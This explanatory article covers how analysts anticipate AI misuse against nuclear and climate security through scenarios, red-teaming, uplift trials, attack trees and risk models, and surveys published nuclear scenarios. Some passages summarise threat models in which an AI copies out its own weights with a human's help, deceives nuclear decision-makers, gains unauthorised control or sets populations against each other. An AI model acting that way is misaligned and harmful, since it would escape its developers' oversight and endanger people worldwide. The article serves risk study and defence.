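# Anticipating the misuse of AI against nuclear and climate security: scenarios, red-teaming and early warning

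## What misuse of AI against nuclear and climate security means

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In nuclear security, a criminal group might use a chatbot to plan a theft of nuclear material, or a government might feed fabricated intelligence to a rival during a crisis. In climate security, someone might corrupt a flood forecast or invent stories that turn two communities against each other over water. The worst of these harms have never happened, so there are no past cases to study. Governments, AI companies and research institutes instead try to anticipate them by writing scenarios of how they could come about, testing AI models and other systems by playing the attacker, and watching for signs that someone has begun to act.

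### Nuclear security and climate security

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, defines "nuclear security" narrowly. The first definition in its *Nuclear Security Glossary* (2020), a working draft, covers preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts against nuclear material, other radioactive material, and associated facilities and activities. The IAEA's published guide *Preventive Measures for Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material out of Regulatory Control* uses nearly the same wording. Nuclear safety, by contrast, deals mainly with accidents.

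Theft and sabotage are the central cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), by Case Lackner and Kara of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck for a non-state group that wants a nuclear device. Such a group probably could not build a modern weapon but might be able to build a crude one, so guarding the material matters more than guarding the knowledge. Sabotage needs no stolen material. An attacker who disabled a nuclear power plant's key safety systems could release radiation that harms people well beyond the site.

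Other writers use the term more broadly to include the spread of nuclear weapons and their use by states. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technological innovation. The risks they raised, only some of which concern guarding nuclear material, included attacks on the people responsible for nuclear forces, new routes to nuclear escalation, and a greater danger of proliferation and terrorism.

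The rest largely concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders about nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, which profiles the American arrangements, lists early warning satellites and radars, the facilities that interpret their data, fixed and mobile command posts, and the land lines and satellite links between them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), NC3 must ensure that an authorised order gets through and also prevent an unauthorised or accidental launch, two requirements that are in tension.

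An attacker could do damage without breaking into any of this equipment. Participants in the discussions behind the NTI study worried that keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person rather than a machine makes the decision, may be necessary but insufficient, because new technology can undermine the information that person relies on. A president who acts on a convincing fake is a nuclear danger even if no one has touched any nuclear material, which is a good reason to prefer the wider sense of nuclear security when the subject is AI.

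Climate security is a looser idea than nuclear security. Kim and Boulanin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Security*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe it as a field of research and policy concerned with how climate change affects peace and security. They trace how extreme weather and environmental decline leave people poorer and short of food, and how political elites or armed groups exploit the resulting grievances. Responses to climate change can also threaten peace. Some governments worry about one such response, solar geoengineering, which means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth.

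A missing container of nuclear material has gone from a definite place, and somebody is responsible for counting it. But when drought, bad government and a false rumour all contribute to a local war, there is no single point at which an observer could say that an attack took place.

### Misuse, accidents and AI acting on its own

Suppose a forecasting system fails to warn a city of a flood. This is misuse if someone tampered with the system's data, and a mistake if the system lacked good measurements from upstream. A stranger possibility is that the system had the right answer but gave a wrong one against its developer's wishes.

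*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sorts harms in roughly this way. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in what the paper calls misalignment, where the system knowingly (in a very broad sense) acts against its developer's intentions. Mistakes involve no adversary. The paper adds structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

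An AI system can be misused without malfunctioning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the user supplies the harmful objective and the system may follow instructions perfectly. Making a model more obedient therefore does not protect against misuse.

Shah and colleagues count an act as misuse only if it goes against the developer's wishes, so their definition would exclude a state that built its own model to deceive a nuclear rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. This broader definition suits nuclear and climate security better, because states are among the most likely and most capable attackers in both.

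Misuse can also overlap with an AI acting on its own. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the company that holds them. The person is misusing an AI system, while the system is pursuing an aim of its own. Shah and colleagues recommend using the defences against both misuse and misalignment in such cases. The first visible sign, perhaps an unexplained transfer of data, might be the same whether the person or the system initiated it, and the response may have to start before anyone knows which it was.

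### Scenarios, red-teaming and early warning

A scenario is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. Its writers draw on what they know about possible attackers, the target, current AI models and past cases. They lay out a threat chain, the ordered steps an attacker must complete before harm occurs, and mark where AI might help or a defender might intervene. The purpose is to find weak points, and a scenario can be useful even if it never comes true. It also gives testers something specific to try. Case Lackner and Kara argue that nuclear experts and AI developers need to work together, because the former will otherwise misjudge what AI can do and the latter will misjudge the nuclear sector. The two groups had so little contact that the Vienna center and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged virtual meetings between them in July and October 2025.

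Red-teaming means testing a system by having people play its adversary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes dedicated teams that look for vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse. They may test an AI model, to see whether it will help with a dangerous step, or a system that someone could use AI to attack, such as a weather forecast. The team starts with a scenario and a system to attack, and records what worked. This record can prove that a weakness exists, but it is much poorer evidence of how much the weakness would help a real attacker. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely compare the results with what motivated people could do using an ordinary web search.

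Uplift is how much better someone does with an AI model than with other public tools alone. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define it this way for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. An alarming answer provides no uplift if any search engine would also have found it, but a dull answer may provide a lot if it saves a beginner from a fatal error. Measuring uplift requires a trial in which some people have the model and others have only the public tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists such trials alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests. Automated tests are broad and easy to repeat, but they capture little of the back-and-forth between a determined person and a model.

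An early warning system monitors indicators, which are observable signs that a scenario may be under way. An indicator could be a cluster of chatbot conversations about one facility's defences, or a forecast that suddenly diverges from measurements on the ground. Red-teaming shows which steps AI makes easier, and so which indicators are worth watching. A program called a classifier often does the first sorting, for instance into concerning and benign conversations. When the result passes a threshold fixed in advance, the system warns someone who can act. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms.

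The people monitoring for warning signs should report what they learn to the scenario writers, because errors in the scenarios carry over into red-teaming and monitoring. If nobody imagined a step, nobody will have tested it, and probably nobody is looking for signs of it.

### Why the historical record helps so little

Insurers and safety engineers estimate risk by counting past events, but this seldom works in security. According to the notes in the IAEA glossary, safety analysts can often use the observed frequency of random events, whereas the likelihood of an attack usually depends on human decisions and is very unlikely to be quantifiable. An attacker may well choose the worst moment to strike, and may change plans on learning what the defenders expect.

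Rarity makes matters worse. The United States used nuclear weapons in war twice, in August 1945, and no state has done so since. Eighty-one years without a repetition sound informative, but a short calculation shows how much they leave open. Suppose that the chance of nuclear use were the same every year and that the years were independent of one another. Even with an annual chance of 3.6 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent probability of eighty-one quiet years in a row:

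(1 − 0.036)^81 ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical convention, the record is compatible with any annual chance from zero to about 3.6 per cent. At the top of that range, the probability of nuclear use in the next fifty years would be 84 per cent. This assumes that the annual chance stays constant, which is doubtful because arsenals, leaders and technologies change. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* reports that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

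There is more data on trafficking in radioactive material. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents in the IAEA's database from 1993 through 2025, of which 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. The intent behind another 24 per cent is unknown. For 2024 alone, the IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents, only three of them with a probable link to trafficking or malicious use. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, and the last seizure of kilograms of potentially weapons-usable material was in 1994. The thousands of minor cases are fair evidence about careless disposal and opportunistic theft, but they provide very little evidence about capable groups seeking material for a weapon, and they would not include a theft that nobody noticed.

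No state or group is known to have altered the planet's climate as a hostile act.

One way round the problem is to break a scenario into its steps. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) sets out the method, in which analysts compute the probability of a scenario from a series of conditional probabilities, each one the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. For three steps:

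P(harm) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying invented figures of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/5 gives 1 in 100. If an AI model raised the middle figure alone to 1/5, the result would double to 1 in 50. An experiment can provide evidence about the middle step, but not about how many people want to make the attempt or whether the guards will stop them. Researchers can therefore have decent evidence that AI makes one step easier and still have no idea of the total risk, and most findings in this field should be read with that limit in mind.

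The tests measure the risk of an attack only indirectly. Gupta and colleagues had people with little or no specialist training write attack plans, which experts then graded, but nobody carried out a plan. The grades are a proxy for how dangerous the plans are, which is itself a proxy for an actual attack. Scholars of nuclear war have long had to rely on similarly partial methods. Scouras, in *Reflections*, considers case studies, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and the theory of complex systems as ways to estimate the chance that deterrence fails, and concludes that none is sufficient alone. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for better evidence may leave society exposed.

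### How uneven the evidence is

At least some tests address nuclear misuse specifically. The trial by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, covered all four CBRN domains and included a nuclear scenario. But Case Lackner and Kara find that AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, perhaps because progress on them seems to require deep expertise and access to secrets. The review by Bengio and colleagues has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear risks. The World Internet Conference report excludes military uses of AI, and therefore much of nuclear security in the broader sense.

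There is far less evidence on climate security, and most of it comes from research on other questions. Kim and Boulanin mainly examine how AI could help, for example by improving disaster warnings, food production and the monitoring of tensions. They also acknowledge that authoritarian regimes could misuse tools for automated social monitoring. This is misuse, but a government spying on its own discontented farmers is a very different threat from an outsider corrupting a storm forecast. To study the second threat, researchers have to draw on related work, such as tests of whether forecasting models resist manipulation, but those tests do not show that a false forecast would lead to violence.

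## How a scenario is built and tested

To write a scenario for the misuse of AI, analysts start from a harm that has not happened and reason back to what someone would have to do to cause it. Nuclear engineers have long done this for accidents. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to do so systematically, mapping complex paths to a reactor accident and estimating how likely they were. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt the approach to AI in detail in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They worked it out on cyberattacks and intend it for nuclear misuse too, but they do not claim that it suits diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects. A war that grows out of drought, grievance and rumour looks very much like such a harm, so the method fits nuclear security better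 than climate security.

### Working back from the harm

A scenario needs a specific harm. "A nuclear incident" is too broad, because stealing material, releasing radiation and provoking a launch with a false warning have hardly any steps in common. Once analysts have chosen a harm, they describe the actor's intent, skills, resources and access. A resentful employee may have access to the site but not know how to cause the harm, while a foreign intelligence service may have plenty of expertise but nobody on the site. A chatbot could more easily make up for the employee's lack of knowledge than for the intelligence service's lack of access.

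Analysts who write down only the first story that occurs to them will overlook others. A table that combines actors with means brings out less obvious pairings, as in this invented example:

| Actor | Help with planning | Fabricated messages | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone extremist | Sabotage of a power plant | Hoax that starts a panic | Set aside: no access |
| Criminal group | Theft of nuclear material | Impersonation of a site manager | Altered stock records |
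| State | Concealment of a weapons programme | Deception of a rival's leader in a crisis | False flood or missile warning |

Real tables soon become unmanageable. Murray and colleagues combined lists of attackers, targets and types of attack and got 560 possibilities. They removed implausible ones, such as hobbyist hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets, and prioritised attacks with precedents and those where AI might add skill, increase the scale or make something new possible. They concede that this favours familiar attacks, but argue that wholly new ones probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That argument is weaker for nuclear security, where there have been so few attacks.

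From the chosen harm the analysts work backwards, asking at each point what must already have happened. This is called backcasting, and it produces an attack tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and the attacker's possible steps branching out below. (Engineers' equivalent for failures is a fault tree. An event tree runs the other way, from a first event to its possible outcomes.) The branches join in two ways. At an AND, the attacker must complete every step: a thief has to get into a store and also get the material out. At an OR, any one branch is enough: the thief might get in with an insider's help or by deceiving a guard. If two such branches have chances p₁ and p₂ and are independent, the chance that at least one works is

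1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With invented values of 0.1 and 0.2, this comes to 0.28. A defender who blocks an AND step stops every route that passes through it, but blocking only one OR branch leaves the thief the other.

How finely to divide the steps is a matter of judgement. Murray and colleagues keep splitting them until an expert could reasonably estimate each one. Splitting further can make the scenario worse by tying it to one method and leaving out others that an expert might have had in mind.

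The analysts then write beside each step what would block it, such as a locked door, a second person who has to approve, or a shortage of material. They should separate barriers that depend on the attacker's ignorance from those that would hold however good the AI model became. A step that the attacker cannot avoid and a defender can observe is also a good candidate for an indicator.

### What AI adds to a chain

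The chance that an attacker completes a whole chain, or P(chain), is again the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Analysts work this out once for an attacker who has every other available tool but no AI model, and again for one who has the model as well. AI's contribution is the difference:

AI's contribution = P(chain with AI) − P(chain without AI)

Take an invented chain of five steps. Four have a probability of 0.5 and the last, perhaps getting hold of the material, has a probability of 0.01. Suppose that AI raises each of the four easier steps to 0.8 and does nothing for the last:

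Without AI: 0.5⁴ × 0.01 = 0.000625, or about 0.06 per cent

With AI: 0.8⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0041, or about 0.4 per cent

The risk has grown more than sixfold, yet more than 99 per cent of attempts still fail, because the hard step succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. Even if AI made the other four steps certain, the overall chance of success could not exceed 1 per cent. Raising the hard step alone from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase the overall chance to about 0.6 per cent, more than all the help with the easy steps does. A test in which a chatbot does well on easy steps is therefore weak evidence of danger, and a modest effect on the hardest step would deserve more attention.

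A sixfold increase matters more if there are many attempts. Murray and colleagues separately estimate how many actors there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. With ten independent attempts a year, the invented chain has about a 0.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once without AI and a 4 per cent chance with it. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, an effect that an estimate of the chain alone would leave out, the figure would be about 8 per cent.

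Most of the probabilities have to come from experts because there are so few cases to count. Murray and colleagues use a structured procedure in which each expert first makes estimates alone, the group discusses them, and each expert revises the estimates before the organisers combine them. For every quantity, the experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. To connect the answers to AI, the organisers name a task from a standard test and ask how likely the attacker would be to succeed with a model that could do that task but nothing much harder. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. NTI used much looser structured interviews, asking its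 32 experts six set questions and reporting the range of their answers without seeking a consensus.

Few people understand both AI and a specialised threat, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play the role of the experts. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, which is encouraging but doesn't show which group was right. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular.

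### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the average success rates of the five steps can give the wrong answer if the steps are not independent. Suppose that half of all attackers are competent enough to complete all four of the easier steps and the other half cannot complete any. Each of these steps still has an average success rate of 0.5, but the chance of completing all four is 0.5, not the 0.0625 calculated earlier. With the last step at 0.01, the chance of completing the whole chain is 0.5 per cent, eight times the original estimate. The formula is still correct if each probability is the chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones, which here is 0.5 for the first step and 1 for each of the next three.

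AI makes the mistake of treating steps as independent more tempting and more serious, since an AI model that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed the problem at length. Most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Correcting this is laborious because any two quantities might be related, and there are ten pairs among five quantities and forty-five among ten. Murray and colleagues do make each step conditional on the steps before it, but they leave out some connections, such as the likelihood that more people would try an attack if it became easier.

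Omitted routes can distort the total even more. Suppose the analysts overlooked a second route, on which an insider raises the chance of the last step to 0.1. That route alone would have a probability of about 0.6 per cent, ten times that of the route they modelled. Engineers sometimes add an allowance for unknown routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. The workshop participants suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help in comparing two precautions, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

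Most chains also describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence, whereas real defenders notice things and attackers change their plans. There is little to check the results against, because there have been no AI-assisted nuclear attacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as varying one input at a time to see how much the result changes, or building several models and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of the total risk but still show that guarding the same step would reduce it most.

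A scenario therefore needs reviewers who look for its faults. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent, along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. But the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of past incidents, and a reviewer of a nuclear scenario would have much less to compare the numbers with. Checking the numbers also doesn't reveal a missing branch. To find one, the analysts need outsiders who know the target or think like the attacker, and who have no stake in the original scenario.

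### The RAND study of extinction

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, applied this kind of reasoning to human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. The researchers started from extinction and examined how AI might cause it through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate. They asked whether AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

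The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, summarises the three routes to human extinction that RAND examined in the nuclear case. A government might deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions. AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, either with persuasive messages about an enemy or with falsified technical data. Or it might gain control without authorisation. The RAND team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

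Vermeer's reason has little to do with AI. People are so numerous and widely dispersed that some would probably survive even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads went off, though the result would still be cataclysmic. The finding is therefore less reassuring for nuclear security than it sounds, because it largely follows from choosing extinction as the harm. Analysts who started instead from a single nuclear strike ordered in response to a forged warning would have far fewer steps to trace back, and would not need to consider whether humanity would survive.

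In the climate case, by contrast, Vermeer's team found what they considered a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. They thought that people could survive an acceleration of ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles, but that someone who deliberately manufactured gases with a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide, on an industrial scale, could make the planet uninhabitable. The report calls this malicious geoengineering, the opposite of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth. The researchers said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental, so they could not say how the chain with AI would differ from the chain without it. They also could not rule out extinction from pathogens.

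In all three cases, AI would need an aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep operating without human maintenance. The attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. The study is mainly about AI as the attacker, but it is also relevant to misuse, because a person who wanted everyone dead could supply the aim, leaving only the other three requirements to meet.

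*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, an outside critique of the result by Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI already in control of society could set one part of the population against another, without needing advanced weapons or having to act quickly. RAND's three cases do not cover this scenario. However, it assumes that the AI has gained control, which may well be the hardest step.

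### A model of concealment and detection

An attack tree suits a single attempt better than a contest that lasts for years. A state that builds nuclear weapons in secret is trying to stay ahead of inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and technology may help both sides. To study that contest, Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, devised a Relative Advantage Index:

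RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is the state's ability to conceal a programme at time t, and D is the ability of others to detect it. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index, P minus D, begins at −30, with detection well ahead. They let P rise along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120 because they assume commercial technology improves steadily until it meets physical limits. D jumps by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments have tended to improve detection after crises. The index determines the chance that a secret programme is caught, which never falls below 10 per cent.

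The model also needs a rate at which states start secret programmes. Allison and Herzog set it at 0.05 a year, or one attempt every twenty years on average. They get this figure by giving each of about ten technologically advanced states a 0.5 per cent annual chance of starting a programme. They compare the rate with the secret programmes discovered since 1991.

Their cases differ in how fast the means of concealment improve. In "Limited AI", models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and P initially doubles roughly every three years. In "Transformative AI", AI speeds up its own development and the doubling time is seven months. "Disruptive AI" lies between them. Allison and Herzog thought in 2025 that the case for a plateau was weakening, because models had begun to produce original proofs. The results below are the chances of at least one undetected programme within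 ten years.

| Case | Doubling time | Constant rate of attempts | More attempts once concealment is far ahead | More attempts, but much better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The 76 per cent figure depends heavily on an assumption about politics. At a constant 0.05 attempts a year, there would be an average of half an attempt per decade. Since inspectors always have at least a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected number of undetected attempts can never exceed 0.45, however good AI becomes. In the Transformative case it is already 0.40. Allison and Herzog reach 1.44, which corresponds to the 76 per cent, by assuming that the rate of attempts rises as much as fourfold once states see that concealment is far ahead of detection. They say they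 chose such values for plausibility, not from precedent. In their own checks, the expected number of undetected programmes more than doubles across the range of values they tried for the increase in attempts.

For this reason, Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, an aid to reasoning, and not a forecast. Its points do not correspond to anything an inspector could measure. The model leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics, and it treats attempts as independent, although one state's programme could well prompt another's. They say analysts lack the data to assign probabilities to the main quantities with any confidence.

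The comparisons between columns are more useful than the percentages. Early and large improvements in detection almost eliminate the risk if concealment improves slowly, but reduce it much less if concealment improves very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the second case it would make more sense to restrict the technology that helps with concealment, or to give states fewer reasons to want the bomb.

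### What AI companies have published

AI companies are well placed to build threat chains because they can test their own models at each step. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. They think such a policy should show how a dangerous ability could lead to harm and use that analysis to justify its thresholds, so that readers can see why a given safeguard is enough.

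Few of the policies came close. Overall scores on 65 weighted criteria ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere. On the part of the review that includes risk modelling, the median score was 16 per cent, and a company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have reached only 47 per cent. That part also covers how companies classify known risks and search for unknown ones, where most scored close to zero, so its scores do not measure step-by-step models alone. Still, they suggest that outsiders have few published models of this kind to challenge.

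There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. The reviewers judged written commitments, and a company may do careful work that it does not publish. A company may even be right to keep a nuclear threat chain private, since a detailed one could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which would let some readers see more than others. Both the review and Murray and colleagues' method also come from SaferAI, a research organisation that naturally thinks risk modelling is important.

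### Vivid detail and false confidence

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less probable. "A dismissed engineer uses a chatbot to plan a theft of nuclear material over a holiday weekend" cannot be more likely than "someone uses AI to help steal nuclear material", because any event that fits the first description also fits the second. Readers may still judge the detailed version more likely because it includes a motive and an opportunity, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If a dismissed engineer were behind one in five AI-assisted thefts, and one in ten of those took place over a holiday weekend, the detailed scenario would cover only one in fifty such thefts, yet an official who had just read it might spend the whole budget on preventing those.

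In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) use scenarios to examine American preparations for AI emergencies in general. They treat the scenarios as illustrations, which must be plausible but need not be certain. For each one, they choose a threat, describe how it might unfold, and ask how the government would detect it, how it would respond, and what is missing. In one scenario, employees at an AI company are worried about a new system but do not know which official to tell. That gap exists even if the rest of the scenario never happens, and their proposed remedy, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise such emergencies, would be useful in many other cases.

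This answer holds when analysts use the scenario to look for gaps, but not when they attach a probability to it or rank threats by how frightening the stories are. Analysts can guard against these mistakes by removing the details one at a time and checking whether the weakness remains. If the holiday weekend matters because fewer guards are on duty, the weakness is a staffing problem that any thief could exploit, with or without a chatbot.

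## Scenarios in which AI is turned against nuclear security

Published scenarios for the nuclear misuse of AI fall into four types. Someone might use AI to help a state or group obtain nuclear weapons or material, to sabotage or infiltrate civil plants and their suppliers, to attack the people and systems of a country's nuclear forces, or to spread false information that pushes a crisis towards nuclear use. Few scenarios set out a full threat chain with a probability at each step. Most take up a paragraph or two in a policy report and record what experts worry about, so their value depends partly on who those experts are.

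NTI's November 2025 study is the broadest. Its 32 interviewees included a former chair and a former vice-chair of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, several physicists and the author Cory Doctorow. None of them worked for a leading AI developer or for an institution in Russia, India or Pakistan. Two held senior posts at NTI, and another helped fund the study.

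NTI sorted the interviewees' answers into three risks and three opportunities. The risks are new weaknesses in nuclear forces and their staff, new pathways to nuclear use, and proliferation and terrorism. The opportunities are more reliable warning of attack, deterrence that is harder to disrupt and less likely to feed an arms race, and better tools for arms control and non-proliferation. NTI calls the report "not a consensus product", so an idea in it may come from only one person, and "several interviewees" does not mean that most of them agreed.

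### Weapons and material

A state with a secret programme and a group that wants one crude device would need very different help from AI. Several of NTI's interviewees were seriously concerned that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make it easier to produce weapons-usable material in secret by making specialist know-how more accessible and steering researchers away from dead ends. They also stressed how hard it still is to create and maintain a weapons enterprise.

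Austin Long, a nuclear scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more sceptical. In a background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he argues that AI can speed up weapon design only for those with plenty of data on how weapons perform. The oldest nuclear powers have that data from their tests and newcomers do not, so AI is unlikely to change how nuclear weapons spread. The possible exception is China, which already has the bomb but has less test data than the United States or Russia.

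The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Long writes about design, while the interviewees worried about material, which is the main obstacle for a newcomer. A lack of test data would not stop a state that needed help only with the material.

A group seeking nuclear material would be more likely to try to steal it than to make it. Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack on a nuclear facility into choosing a target, planning and acquiring skills, and carrying out the plan. The experts at their meetings expected AI to help mainly with the first two, because a model can process public documents that are too numerous and technical for most people. Some doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also search large amounts of data. AI would do little to help with the hardest step at the highest-risk facilities, where an attacker would probably still have to get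 past armed guards and fortified barriers.

A facility's operator has no way to notice an attacker planning from public documents. The company that runs the AI model might notice suspicious questions, but not if the attacker downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are freely available, and runs it privately. Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the nuclear side will have to do most of the defending. They suggest that states reconsider how much they publish about their facilities, though publishing less would hurt residents and journalists, who rely on the same documents.

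A state programme leaves more traces, since it usually has to buy equipment. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research organisation, used machine learning to search trade records for suspicious buyers and sellers. They found twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual searches had, and 50 new leads in more than 4 million records. A lead is only a reason to look further, and the count does not show how many of the 50 were breaking any rules.

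### Plants and their suppliers

A saboteur could attack a nuclear plant through its supply chain. In *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, Lackner and Zarka (2025) draw on a two-day workshop with 23 experts on AI, cybersecurity and the nuclear industry. One of their main concerns is that a criminal or terrorist could use AI to fabricate staff, test results or certificates, pose as a trusted supplier, and get a counterfeit part into a plant. Most counterfeit parts are dangerous only because they are badly made, but someone could design one to cause an emergency.

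This kind of deception has worked before, though not in a nuclear plant. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms to recognise security threats, hired a North Korean hacker who had used deepfake technology to create a false identity. Video interviews and background checks did not expose the hacker.

Lackner and Zarka thought that AI would mostly improve existing kinds of attack. Even that could cause trouble, because nuclear operators already face many cyberattacks, though few are sophisticated enough to take up much of their specialists' time. If a plant faced 1,000 attempts a month and AI raised the share needing a specialist from 1 to 5 per cent, the same specialists would have fifty cases instead of ten, and a dangerous one would be easier to miss.

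They made this judgement in April 2025, when they also thought the models' tendency to produce confident falsehoods offered some protection, since it could mislead an attacker as easily as anyone else. They expected this protection to shrink as the models improved, and it has probably shrunk a good deal since.

A forged certificate can lead to reactor damage only if the part passes the plant's own tests, is installed where its failure would matter, and fails in a way that the remaining safety systems cannot handle. The first sign of fraud might be a laboratory that has no record of issuing the certificate, or a supplier whose employees nobody has met. Lackner and Zarka suggest using AI to detect false credentials and map weak points in the supply chain, although they doubt that anyone can trace the whole chain. Some components have only one supplier, so an operator who finds a problem may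 have nowhere else to buy them.

Nuclear plants are also starting to use AI, which gives attackers something new to tamper with. A corrupted system may be hard to recognise because even its developers often cannot say what rules it has learned. Lackner and Zarka therefore want people to keep authority over important decisions in a plant.

### The people who run nuclear forces

Attacking a nuclear arsenal through its staff would require patience and a great deal of data, so the attacker would probably be a hostile state. "You don't have to touch a system to attack it," one of NTI's interviewees said. AI could sift data from people's phones, apps and purchases to identify those with nuclear duties, and could tailor deception or harassment to each of them. One interviewee imagined a "digital decimation", prepared over years, that would reduce a country's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or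 more when the attacker set it off.

Governments have traditionally protected nuclear forces by vetting staff to exclude people whose judgement or loyalty is in doubt, or who could be blackmailed. NTI argues that vetting is based on the assumption that a person's weaknesses don't depend on what an adversary does, which fails if the adversary can study thousands of people and spend years trying to influence each one.

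Still, the attacker would need many people to falter at the same moment, and could hardly rehearse it. Large arsenals are spread out so that they can survive heavy losses. The precedents NTI cites are only partly comparable. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used Facebook data to build psychological profiles of users and target them with tailored messages that stoked anger and division. After a Ukrainian missile strike killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023, the Russian government said their mobile phone use had revealed their position. These cases are good evidence that personal data can help someone target voters or soldiers, but not that AI could manipulate a missile crew.

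Such a campaign would be hard to spot because the messages might go only to private accounts, which employers do not monitor. Shirley Ann Jackson, president emerita of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed planting decoys in commercial data, such as the profile of a fictitious launch officer. Anyone who contacted the decoy would reveal an interest in launch officers. Ordinary fraudsters would presumably contact it too, so defenders would need several decoys and a way to distinguish a pattern of targeting from the usual spam.

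### False information in a crisis

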